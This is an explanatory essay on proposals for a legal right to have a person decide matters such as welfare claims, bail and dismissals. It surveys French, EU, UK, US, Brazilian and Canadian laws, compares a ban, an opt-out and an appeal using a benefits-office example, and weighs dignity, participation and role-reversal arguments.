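# Proposals for a General Legal Right to a Human Decision

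## What a right to a human decision would guarantee

A right to a human decision is a legal entitlement to have a person make, or remake, a decision about oneself. The decisions at issue are mostly ones that governments make in large numbers, such as whether to pay a welfare claim or release a defendant on bail, and that software can now make without anyone looking at the case. French law has contained a version of the right since 1978 and European Union law since 1995. The right guarantees that a person decides, but not that the decision will be correct or favourable, and that person may still use a computer.

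### The case of Catherine Taylor

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq illustrates the worry behind the right with a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. In Huq's telling, the authorities denied an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, federal housing assistance after she failed an automated background check. The mistake was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" looked into the result.

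The court record differs on the main point. Taylor sued the company that ran the check, and the judge set out the facts in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2011). Taylor and her husband applied to the Benton Public Housing Authority in 2008 and reached the top of the waiting list in April 2010. At the screening meeting, an employee named Wanda Taylor (no relation) ran both names through a commercial records search. The report on Catherine Taylor listed five entries. Two were for a "Chantel Taylor" who had the same date of birth and Florida convictions for child abuse. The other three were for another Catherine Taylor with the same date of birth, who had Illinois convictions for theft, forgery and drug possession and the word "Troy" tattooed on her left ankle.

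Wanda Taylor doubted the first name at once. She looked at the applicant's ankle, found no tattoo, struck out the Chantel entries and wrote "no tattoo" in the margin. Midpage's *Catherine Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc* (2013), a summary of Catherine Taylor's unsuccessful appeal, reports that the authority cleared the matter up in five to ten minutes. It approved the couple the same day. They never received a voucher because Catherine Taylor had meanwhile found a job, which took the family over the income limit.

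A machine searched some records, but a person decided. The case is still useful to anyone drafting a right to a human decision, because it shows what the person needed in order to help. Wanda Taylor had the applicant in the room, a report with physical details she could check, and the power to disregard that report. Without any one of these, the outcome might have been the one in Huq's version. Data-protection law would probably not have helped the applicant either. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found no evidence that the report was "technically inaccurate", since the other two women had committed the crimes it listed.

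The next afternoon, however, the company ran a second search with more identifying information from the housing authority and found no criminal history. Better data at the start would have spared Taylor the episode without any right to a human decision. One case cannot show which remedy works more often, and it is weak evidence of how clerks generally behave when a report looks damning.

### How a machine reaches a decision

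In an automated decision, a machine produces the outcome of an individual case, and no person judges that case before the result goes out. People are always involved at other stages, such as writing the rules, choosing the data and buying the system.

The oldest kind of automated decision uses nothing most people would call artificial intelligence. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (Langford, 2020) reports that Norway was already calculating housing benefits fully automatically in 1972. This kind of program applies written rules to recorded facts such as income and rent. When it goes wrong, either a fact is wrong or a programmer has misread the rule, and a patient person can trace the error.

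A machine-learning system works from past records instead. Suppose an agency wants to predict which claims are ineligible. Its staff collect several years of closed claims, each with some recorded facts (income, household size, work history, address) and a label for how the claim turned out, eligible or ineligible. Training software then searches for a function that predicts the right label from the facts as often as possible across the whole collection. The agency runs the facts of each new claim through this function and gets a score, for example 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score means that past claims with similar facts often turned out to be ineligible. The software refuses every claim that scores above a cut-off, say 0.7, that someone at the agency has already picked.

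The score thus reflects a pattern in old files. Huq stresses that such classifications rest on correlation, not cause. An address may raise a claimant's score even though living there makes nobody ineligible. If earlier staff wrongly refused a certain kind of claimant, the files record those claimants as ineligible and the function will reproduce the mistake. The cut-off looks like a technical setting but is a policy choice, because lowering it refuses more people who qualify and pays fewer who do not.

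Some of these systems are also hard to explain to the people they affect. A "random forest", one common method, builds thousands of small decision trees, each from a random sample of the old records, and returns whatever most of the trees predict. It contains no single rule that an official could copy into a refusal letter.

According to Huq, the way these tools work also determines where the state can sensibly use them. They suit decisions that the state makes in high volume, with plenty of past data and a factual outcome to predict, such as decisions on welfare claims, bail and hiring. They do not suit most civil and criminal trials, or ethical questions.

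Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't fit this description well. Their developers train them on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and then train them further to follow instructions. An agency can give such a model the claimant's letters, a doctor's report and the text of the regulation, and get back a proposed decision with a page of reasons, without having an archive of its own labelled claims. The model can take in a fact that the form has no box for, such as "no tattoo", and it will produce an answer on questions of judgement, such as whether a claimant had good cause for missing an appointment. Huq's boundary, which depends on a supply of past data, therefore excludes much less than it did in 2020. A claimant can read and dispute the written reasons, which is more than a score of 0.82 allows. But the model generates those reasons as text,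 and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the decision. A right drafted with only scoring systems in mind may fail to cover language models, or may cover them by accident.

Public bodies have used the older methods widely enough to cause some large failures. Langford draws on a 2019 report by Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty, who found governments automating eligibility checks, benefit calculations, fraud detection and risk scores. In Ontario, 1,132 eligibility errors affected payments worth US$101 million. In Australia, the government automatically issued half a million flawed debt notices totalling US$0.85 billion. Langford cautions against reading too much into such cases, and notes that the Ontario errors were plain in 2015 but hard to find in later audits. These figures count mistakes in two systems from before the spread of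 language models, and do not show what share of public decisions machines make in 2026. Anyone drafting a right for a particular agency should ask how many decisions it issues with no person judging the case, since the right's scope and cost depend on the answer.

### From the French law of 1978 to Huq's article

The idea is much older than current technology. France adopted its law on data processing, files and liberties in January 1978, and the final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Under Article 2, no court decision that involves an assessment of human conduct may rest on automated processing that yields a profile of the person or their personality, while administrative and private decisions of that type may not have such processing as their *sole* basis.

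Huq describes the second sentence as an extension of the same rule to the administration, but the word "sole" makes it much weaker. A French judge could not base a decision on an automated profile at all, while a welfare office could if it also relied on something else. Words like "sole" determine how much machine involvement triggers a right. Later European law has kept the weaker version.

Article 2 is also limited to decisions that involve assessing human conduct. A housing benefit that follows from income and rent probably involves no such assessment, so a program like the Norwegian one could have kept issuing decisions. Article 3 went further in one respect. Already in 1978, it gave everyone a right to know and contest both the information and the reasoning used in automated processing when somebody invoked the results against them.

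The European Union took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The directive required member states to pass laws giving people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. States did this in different ways. Italy banned exclusive reliance on automated processing in judicial proceedings, but gave people only a right to object when private firms used it. The right had little practical effect almost everywhere. Huq mentions a single German ruling that touched on it, in which the court held that credit scoring fell outside it. One reason may be that many countries already let people appeal against government decisions of any kind, so Article 15 added less protection in public offices than in banks.

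The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly across the European Union since May 2018, carries the right forward in Article 22, in its chapter on the rights of the data subject. Huq found no US law that explicitly creates the right, but he found legal fragments that point towards it. These include the right to a jury trial and a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

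He concluded that no jurisdiction had defined precisely what the right entails, clearly justified it, or marked out where it should apply. Legislators have since done some work on the definition. The United Kingdom's current provision on *Automated individual decision-making* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the definition depends on what counts as "meaningful". His complaint about justification is harder to meet, because a statute can define a right more easily than it can explain why the right should exist.

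### What a drafter has to settle

Anyone drafting or evaluating such a right faces these questions, and the early answers constrain the later ones.

1. What form should the right take? A legislature can forbid a machine to make a given kind of decision at all (a ban). It can let people ask in advance for a human decision-maker (an opt-out), or let the machine go first and have a person reconsider on request (an appeal to a person).
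2. Which interest does it protect? Fewer errors, a chance to be heard and a proper statement of reasons are different goods, and Huq argues that no such ground justifies the right in general.
3. What counts as a human decision? Wanda Taylor's check plainly does. An official who confirms two hundred refusals before lunch is a harder case.
4. What must public bodies in the European Union do already? The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has its own rules on human oversight and explanation.
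5. Would a person make fewer mistakes than the machine, and would those mistakes fall more evenly on different groups?
6. How many people would use the right, and what would the extra staff cost?
7. Would another measure do the same job better? Huq's candidate is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", by which he means one built on sound data, up to industry standards, and compatible with due process, privacy and equality.

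Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year by machine. It grants 70,000, including 3,000 it should have refused, and refuses 30,000, including 5,000 it should have granted.

| Outcome | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 67,000 | 3,000 | 70,000 |
| Refusals | 25,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| All claims | 92,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |

The office gets 92 per cent of its decisions right, but that figure is of little use to a claimant who has been refused, because one refusal in six is wrong, compared with roughly one grant in twenty-three. Of the year's claimants, 72,000 qualify for the benefit. The office rightly pays 67,000 of them and wrongly refuses 5,000, so an eligible person has about a 7 per cent chance of being refused.

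The two kinds of error also affect different people. A wrongly refused claimant goes without money and has every reason to complain, while someone paid in error has no reason to complain and may not know about the mistake. The public pays for that error, though the recipient may have to repay the money if the office finds out. Unlike the office in this example, a real office would not know the figures in the "Wrong" column unless its staff rechecked a sample of claims, including those it granted.

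## Choosing a form: ban, opt-out or appeal to a person

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, names the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the supporters of such a right. The paper finds three main versions in their proposals: a ban, an opt-out and an appeal to a person. The choice of version determines who has to act, and when, before a person looks at the case.

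### The three forms in a benefits office

Take the benefits office that decides 100,000 claims a year by machine, grants 70,000 and refuses 30,000, with 5,000 of the refusals wrong.

Under a ban, the legislature requires in advance that officials decide all 100,000 claims, whether or not the claimants care who does so. A narrower ban would let the software grant claims but not refuse them. It would then grant 70,000 claims at once and pass the other 30,000 to officials, including all 5,000 that it would have wrongly refused. Officials would not see the 3,000 claims it granted by mistake. Another drawback is that they would know the software had not granted any claim that reached them, even if nobody showed them a score.

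Under an opt-out, applicants choose before the decision is made. The office tells them that a machine will decide and gives them a box to tick if they want an official instead. Nobody yet knows which claims the machine would get wrong, so people choose according to how much they trust machines or officials in general.

Under an appeal to a person, the machine decides every claim first. A claimant who is refused can ask an official to review the decision, and the official can confirm or replace it. The claimant usually goes without the money in the meantime, unless the law requires the office to pay until the review is over.

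Suppose 4,000 people a year use the right, a number chosen only to compare an opt-out with an appeal. If the people who opt out resemble claimants in general, the machine would have wrongly refused 5 per cent of them, or 200. If the people who appeal resemble refused claimants in general, the machine wrongly refused one in six of them, or about 670. With the same amount of work, officials would therefore reach more than three times as many wrong refusals under an appeal as under an opt-out.

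| Form | Claims an official decides | Machine's wrong refusals that an official sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all machine decisions | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Ban on machine refusals only | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Opt-out, 4,000 users | 4,000 | about 200 |
| Appeal to a person, 4,000 users | 4,000 | about 670 |

The gap between the last two rows would grow if wrongly refused claimants appealed more often than rightly refused ones. It would shrink if people with unusual circumstances, whom the machine handles badly, could tell in advance that this applied to them and opt out. Officials may also see a wrong refusal without correcting it, and officials who decide all the claims will make mistakes too.

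*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes the opt-out as "exit" and the appeal as "voice", terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit is a weaker remedy against the state than against a firm, because a dissatisfied customer can go to another shop, but a benefits claimant who opts out must still deal with the same office.

A legislature can also combine the forms. The primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) includes all three in one list of rights and duties. States should reserve tasks for humans where a machine would risk violating human dignity. People should be able to refuse to interact with an AI system where that could harm their dignity, and to demand that a person review decisions an AI system made or informed.

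### Bans: firing, medical care and the courts

The newest ban, California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), concerns work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and employers do not have to comply until 1 July 2027. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon had told the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's productivity system generated warnings and dismissals automatically, "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that a system fired anyone and said supervisors could override it, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

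Under the enacted text, as it appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone, and an employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the system's output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Employees get a written notice with the decision and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

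The word "or" is the weak point in the rule on corroboration, because it lets the reviewer check the system's output against the system's own data. Suppose a warehouse system logs forty idle minutes for a worker who was helping an injured colleague. The log would support the system's output, and only a witness could correct the record.

The Act covers every branch of state government, as well as cities, counties and school districts, but only as employers. A welfare office in California may not let software dismiss a caseworker, but the Act does not address whether software may refuse a claimant. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US state had banned sole reliance on software for the employment decisions the Act covers.

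The Act does not define "solely" or "primarily", but it shifts the burden of proof, which is a useful model for similar laws. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer has the records. The clause is flawed, however, because it applies to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the prohibitions apply to discipline and termination. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed "deactivation" from the other provisions, so they probably left it here by mistake. An employer who dismisses someone may therefore argue that the burden does not shift.

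The Act is the legislature's second attempt. Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* reports that one of his concerns was its "unfocused notification" rules. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the replacement in February 2026, and the veto of SB 7 formally stood on 2 March, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The legislature then narrowed the replacement. An early draft gave workers the right to a copy of the last twelve months of their data and the right to sue for damages. The final Act gives them a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. California's unions sponsored the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers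 from AI risks* (2026).

Some bans reserve a job for people without regulating how they make each decision. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, describes two from the same session. One keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings, and the other requires public school employees and contractors to be human. Such a law is easy to check, because an inspector only has to find out who holds the post, but it doesn't stop that person from copying whatever a machine suggests.

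Health insurance has the clearest examples of a ban on machine refusals. Insurers in the United States can decline to pay for treatment that they judge not "medically necessary". California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make that judgement, and forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. A Texas law of 2025 bars companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". In Arizona, an insurer's medical director has had to review each denial based on medical necessity individually since July 2026. Patients do not have to request these protections. The Texas wording covers much more than a ban on decisions made "solely" by machine, because it also applies when a human reviewer signs a refusal that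 a machine partly made.

Courts are the oldest candidate for a ban, and France's 1978 law already restricted the use of automated profiles there. In a 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, opposed replacing human judges with AI. Her report does not bind states. Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, proposes a right to a human judge to protect a fair trial.

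### Opt-outs: two declarations and an abandoned rule

The Public Voice, a coalition of civil-society groups, published the broadest wording in its Universal Guidelines for AI in October 2018. The guidelines give everyone the right to "a final determination made by a person". They do not limit this right to particular sectors or set a condition that triggers it, and they address companies as well as governments, but they have no legal force. The wording is also vague about timing. A claimant could read it as a right to insist on an official from the start, which would be an opt-out, or as a right to have an official reconsider the machine's decision. According to the explanatory notes, in some settings, such as self-driving cars, a person can only assess what happened after the machine has failed.

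The White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and to reach someone who can put problems right. It covered public- and private-sector systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

Part of it did briefly become a rule for federal agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget told them to offer an opt-out from AI that affected people's rights, where practicable, along with human consideration of complaints. After the change of president in January 2025, the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website, and in April the same office replaced its instructions. Under the new version, agencies must give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when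 "high-impact" AI harms them. The new instructions thus kept the appeal but dropped the opt-out, although the two administrations had very different views on AI regulation.

### Appeals to a person

Most legislation on the subject uses some version of the appeal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies on human oversight, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. Of the 19 it discusses in that category, 12 also give people a right to human intervention afterwards. Many of these laws follow Article 22 of the GDPR, which is worded as a ban but has exceptions that provide for an appeal.

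The United Kingdom has now made appeal to a person its main protection. Its previous rule allowed solely automated decisions with serious effects only on the basis of a contract, legal authority or the person's explicit consent. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* describes how the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this restriction with a general permission, subject to safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits.

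The safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026, as Samiul Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. This Huq is not the author of *A Right to a Human Decision*. The safeguards cover significant decisions that public bodies or companies make solely by automated processing and base at least partly on personal data. People must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

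Opinions differ on how much the change has weakened the public's rights. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's commercial outlook on AI had "decimated" people's protections, according to Computer Weekly. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities, points out that organisations must still explain the logic and consequences of their automated decisions clearly, and suggests that this may hold back widespread use. Both could be right, because a council that cannot explain its system may choose not to automate, while a claimant whose council does automate has lost the old presumption against automated decisions.

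The safeguards also stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the machine's recommendation largely determined the result. Samiul Huq would fill this gap with an older rule of English public law. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the legal question. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should therefore investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. This is a useful extra duty, but courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Claimants would have to go to court to enforce it and would still have no right to a fresh decision by a person.

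An appeal also fails when the organisation does not realise that it is automating decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Such an employer will not tell rejected applicants that they can ask for a person to review the decision. The sample was small and covered only hiring, but a benefits office whose staff approve the software's recommendations without checking them could make the same mistake.

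The Online Privacy Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have let people request human review of some decisions that companies made solely by automated processing. It never became law.

Colorado went further in its AI law of 2024, which covers systems that make, or are "a substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, health care and essential government services. After an adverse decision, the organisation using the system must give reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". These duties fall on those "doing business" in the state, a phrase that fits companies better than public agencies. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026 and has reopened the law more than once. The 2024 wording is a useful model, but the current statute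 may impose different duties.

Brazil's data-protection law of 2018 originally gave people a right to have a natural person review decisions made solely by automated processing. The government removed the reference to a natural person before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the restoration in 2019. People still have a right to a review, but another machine could carry it out, and an agency can now have a second language model review a file for a few pence. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies would restore human review for people affected by high-risk systems.

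### Canada's graduated rule

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, bases the form of protection on how serious a decision's effects could be. It binds federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. Before launch, a department answers a questionnaire about the system, the data and the people affected. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little, brief and reversible effects) to Level IV (very serious and irreversible effects). The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

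In a benefits office, a Level II system could refuse claims by itself. At Level III, officials would have to make the final decision on every claim the system handled, including approvals. This is in effect a ban on fully automated decisions at the upper levels, while applicants at the lower levels can use whatever ordinary routes of challenge the department must tell them about.

The approach concentrates officials' time on the decisions that do most damage when they go wrong. It also avoids the word "solely", because the directive covers systems that merely assist an official. But the department scores its own system. Scores from 26 to 50 per cent put a system at Level II, and scores from 51 to 75 per cent put it at Level III. A department that takes enough of the listed precautions can deduct 15 per cent, so a system with a raw score of 55 per cent can drop to Level II, where a human decision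 is not required. The deduction may be fair, since precautions do lower the risk, but the department has an interest in the result. The directive is also an instruction to departments, so it gives a refused applicant no personal right to a human decision.

### The UK committee's proposals

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made the most detailed recent official criticism of the appeal in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. One of the committee's concerns is that people often do not know that AI is being used in ways that affect them.

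The committee wants clearer and stronger rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it adds that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, would also require the reviewer to have the authority and time to act on that view.

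Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee would also require organisations to disclose their use of AI systems with significant effects and explain what they use them for. This would support both an opt-out and an appeal, since people can use neither without knowing that a machine is involved. The committee would also ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling, and require prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights. The bans concern particular technologies, so a benefits office could still issue automated refusals if its system had approval. The committee did not draft clauses.

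The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments. The 2025 Act lets ministers define in regulations when human involvement counts as meaningful, so they could act on that point without waiting for an AI bill.

### How close each text comes to a general right

A general right would cover all kinds of public decisions, bind the bodies that make them, and give the person affected an entitlement they can claim. None of these texts fully does all three.

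| Text | Who must comply | Trigger | What the person gets | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | Employers, public and private | "solely"; "primarily" | No dismissal or discipline by machine alone; human corroboration | Signed; operative July 2027 |
| Medical-necessity laws (California, Texas, Arizona) | Health insurers and their reviewers | Denial of care | A clinician's decision before refusal | In force |
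| UN rapporteur's report | Nobody; addressed to states | Judging | A human judge | Recommendation, 2025 |
| Universal Guidelines for AI | Nobody; addressed to all | None | A final decision by a person | Voluntary, 2018 |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Nobody; addressed to all | Meaningful effect on rights or services | Opt-out "where appropriate" | Abandoned, 2025 |
| UK 2025 Act | Public bodies and companies | "solely" | Information, representations, human intervention, challenge | In force since February 2026 |
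| Online Privacy Act | Companies | "solely" | Human review on request | Never passed |
| Colorado AI law (2024 text) | Those "doing business" in the state | "substantial factor" | Appeal, with human review if feasible | Start postponed in 2025 to June 2026; check current text |
| Brazil's AI bill | Users of high-risk systems | High risk | Human review | Passed by the Senate, December 2024 |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Assists or replaces an official; impact level | Human final decision at Levels III and IV | In force since 2019 |

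The Universal Guidelines come closest to a general right in scope but are the furthest from being law. Among binding texts, the UK's comes closest because it applies across sectors and gives people entitlements they can claim, but the word "solely" excludes every case in which an official takes a meaningful part. Canada's directive also covers software that only assists, and it can guarantee that a human makes the final decision, but it gives applicants no entitlements to claim. SB 947, the medical laws and the proposals on judges each cover a single field. Someone drafting a general right could start from the British list of entitlements and the Canadian scope. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, sets out the legal scholar Yuval Shany's argument that such a right is already emerging in international human rights law.

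### What speaks for each form

The case for a ban is that it protects people who would never opt out or appeal, even after a wrong refusal, because they are ill, cannot read the letter or do not know that a machine decided. A ban is also hard for an agency to weaken through small print or a slow complaints process. However, it overrides people who would prefer a quick machine decision, and it takes up officials' time with thousands of straightforward claims. Lobel (2024) objects in *Automation Rights* that lawmakers insist on human involvement most strongly where the stakes are highest, although there is significant evidence that automation works well in those fields. If that is right for a particular kind of decision, a ban there would do harm. This has to be tested for each kind of decision, which is a reason to write bans narrowly.

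A ban on machine refusals meets part of the objection about cost. In the benefits office, it requires 30,000 human decisions instead of the 100,000 required by a full ban, and under both a person sees every claim the machine would wrongly refuse. In effect, everyone the machine would refuse gets an automatic appeal before the money stops. But officials may not correct the wrong refusals, especially when they know that the machine has already turned the claim down.

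An appeal to a person is cheaper than a ban or an opt-out, and it directs staff effort to cases where a complaint suggests that something may be wrong. If the agency keeps a record of successful appeals, it can also find mistakes that its software may be making in other cases. But an appeal does nothing for people who do not ask for one. It suits decisions where waiting is tolerable and the agency can easily correct a mistake, such as a small change to a monthly payment, much better than it suits an eviction or the loss of someone's only income.

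The opt-out is the most attractive form in principle, since it leaves the choice to the person concerned, but the least attractive in a high-volume office, where the agency has to run two systems side by side without knowing how many people will choose each. Claimants choose before they know whether they have a problem, and those who choose an official may wait longer. A law with an opt-out should at least forbid the agency to treat people worse for using it, as SB 947 does for employees who exercise their rights.

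The opt-out makes sense for the conversation that comes before a decision. Someone who struggles to explain a complicated illness to a chatbot notices right away, and can ask for a person while there is still time to get the facts into the file. In the 2021 primer, the right of refusal covers interaction with AI systems, and review by a person covers decisions that an AI system has made or informed. A benefits law could follow the same division, with an opt-out for interviews and help with forms, an appeal to a person for most decisions, and a ban on machine refusals where a mistake could leave someone without a home or their only income.

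## Deciding which interest the right protects

The best form for the right depends on which interest it protects. A claimant who wants to be heard needs access to a person before the decision, while one who wants a mistake corrected needs it afterwards. Someone who only wants to know why their claim was refused may not need a person.

Huq asks whether any of the possible purposes justifies a general right. People already design, train and maintain every automated decision system, so a right to some human involvement would change nothing. The right has to add a person who judges the case after the machine has classified it. A justification must therefore explain why a person matters at that stage, and the explanation must hold across all the decisions that machines can sensibly make. Leaving aside accuracy, where he expects machines to do better than people in most cases, he finds that no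 interest meets this standard. On this view, people who ask for a human decision may have something real to protect, but a human decision is the wrong way to protect it.

One case can test all the interests. A woman on disability benefit has to return a review form by 1 March. She goes into hospital on 20 February, comes home on 10 March and posts the form two days later. The office's software records the form as late and stops her payments, and no official looks at the file. The regulations allow the office to accept a late form if the claimant had "good cause".

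### Why "dignity" does not settle the matter

Many people would say that the office has offended the woman's dignity, but Huq objects that the word has too many meanings to settle anything. He cites a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices alone used it in five different ways. He thinks it becomes useful only once a fuller moral theory gives it content. In the hospital case, dignity could require that an official hear the woman out, or equally that she not have to describe her illness to a stranger.

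Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, are more sympathetic to the idea of dignity but also find it too malleable to work as a legal test. They distinguish inherent dignity, the worth that everyone has as a human being, from recognition dignity, which requires the state to respect each person's particular circumstances. In practice, inherent dignity mostly protects people from interference. Only recognition dignity helps the woman, because her complaint is that the office ignored her circumstances.

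*A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, by Shany, gives a more definite version of the dignity argument. Shany argues that power over someone's fate puts the decision-maker above that person, so letting a machine decide may suggest that machines rank above people. Huq mentions a similar theory, Jeremy Waldron's account of dignity as a rejection of social ranking, but sees no obvious link with algorithms. Shany's argument provides one. The argument isn't conclusive, because the benefits office, not its software, has power over a claimant, and few drivers feel that a speed camera outranks them. Shany claims only that automated decisions carry this meaning "in the eyes of some". A drafter who wants to protect dignity will do better to name the particular interest at stake.

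### Taking part in the decision

One argument for the right is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, whatever the result. An automated decision gives them no part, so a person should decide. To support the claim that people have this interest, supporters point to the tradition that everyone should have a day in court and to the need people feel to explain their actions. Some add that citizens can be expected to be loyal to the law only if it treats them as responsible equals.

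Huq doubts the first step because the law rarely protects participation for its own sake. The best American example is the criminal defendant's right to a lawyer of their choice or to self-representation. But most defendants let a lawyer speak for them, which suggests the law protects the choice of a representative. Those who represent themselves must follow strict formalities. Huq treats current law only as a rough guide to what matters, and admits he may have no complete answer to someone who believes the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation.

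Huq also doubts that a person who wants to take part in a decision is best served by dealing with a human. An official may be rushed, hostile or embarrassing to talk to. As an alternative, he cites Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users, according to a 2018 press report, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Once other needs are met by other means, he thinks, the wish for a human decision-maker looks like "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share.

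The best reply is that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. A juror could one day be the defendant, so judging carries a sense of "there but for the grace of god". This also makes judgment a form of self-rule, because citizens apply to each other rules that bind them all. A machine never faces trial, so it cannot judge on these terms, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

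Role reversal gives a reason to prefer a human judge that does not depend on results. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this reason would hold even if machines became better by every measure of outcomes. A sceptic might reply that role reversal matters only because it makes judges careful and restrained, so a machine that was equally careful would do just as well. Anyone who rejects this reply must think that judgment by an equal is valuable in itself, and must accept some additional mistakes to preserve it.

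The argument also supports less than a general right. Its main example is the criminal jury, and Henderson and Brennan-Marquez defend only "certain spheres of human judgment". The roles in the hospital case are reversible, because a caseworker could also fall ill, miss a deadline and need the same benefit. But the office is deciding whether to accept a form, which involves far less condemnation than a criminal verdict. The argument would be stronger if the office accused the woman of fraud.

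The two authors connect role reversal with mercy, which they consider impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already dismissed mercy as a basis for the right, because nobody is entitled to it. However, a person can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it, as a prisoner petitioning for a pardon does. A claimant could likewise have a right to put her case to an official with the power to make an exception. Whether mercy can be automated depends on what it means. If it means departing from a rule for compassionate reasons, a language model could recommend that. If it must come from someone who might need it in turn, the definition itself excludes machines.

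### Giving reasons to someone who can respond

The woman may care less about taking part than about telling the office that she was in hospital. The argument based on this interest has four steps.

1. The person affected knows something relevant that the machine does not.
2. Only a human decision-maker can take that information in.
3. Once an official has it, decisions will improve overall.
4. No other remedy would do as well.

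In 2020 the second step was reasonable, because most scoring systems accepted only a fixed set of facts. Huq attacks the others.

His main worry is who will appeal. He imagines two groups, named after the applicant in Cathy O'Neil's story. The Catherine Taylors have been wrongly refused, while the Elizabeth Taylors have been rightly refused and appeal anyway. Wealth, education and confidence may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and an official can't easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones.

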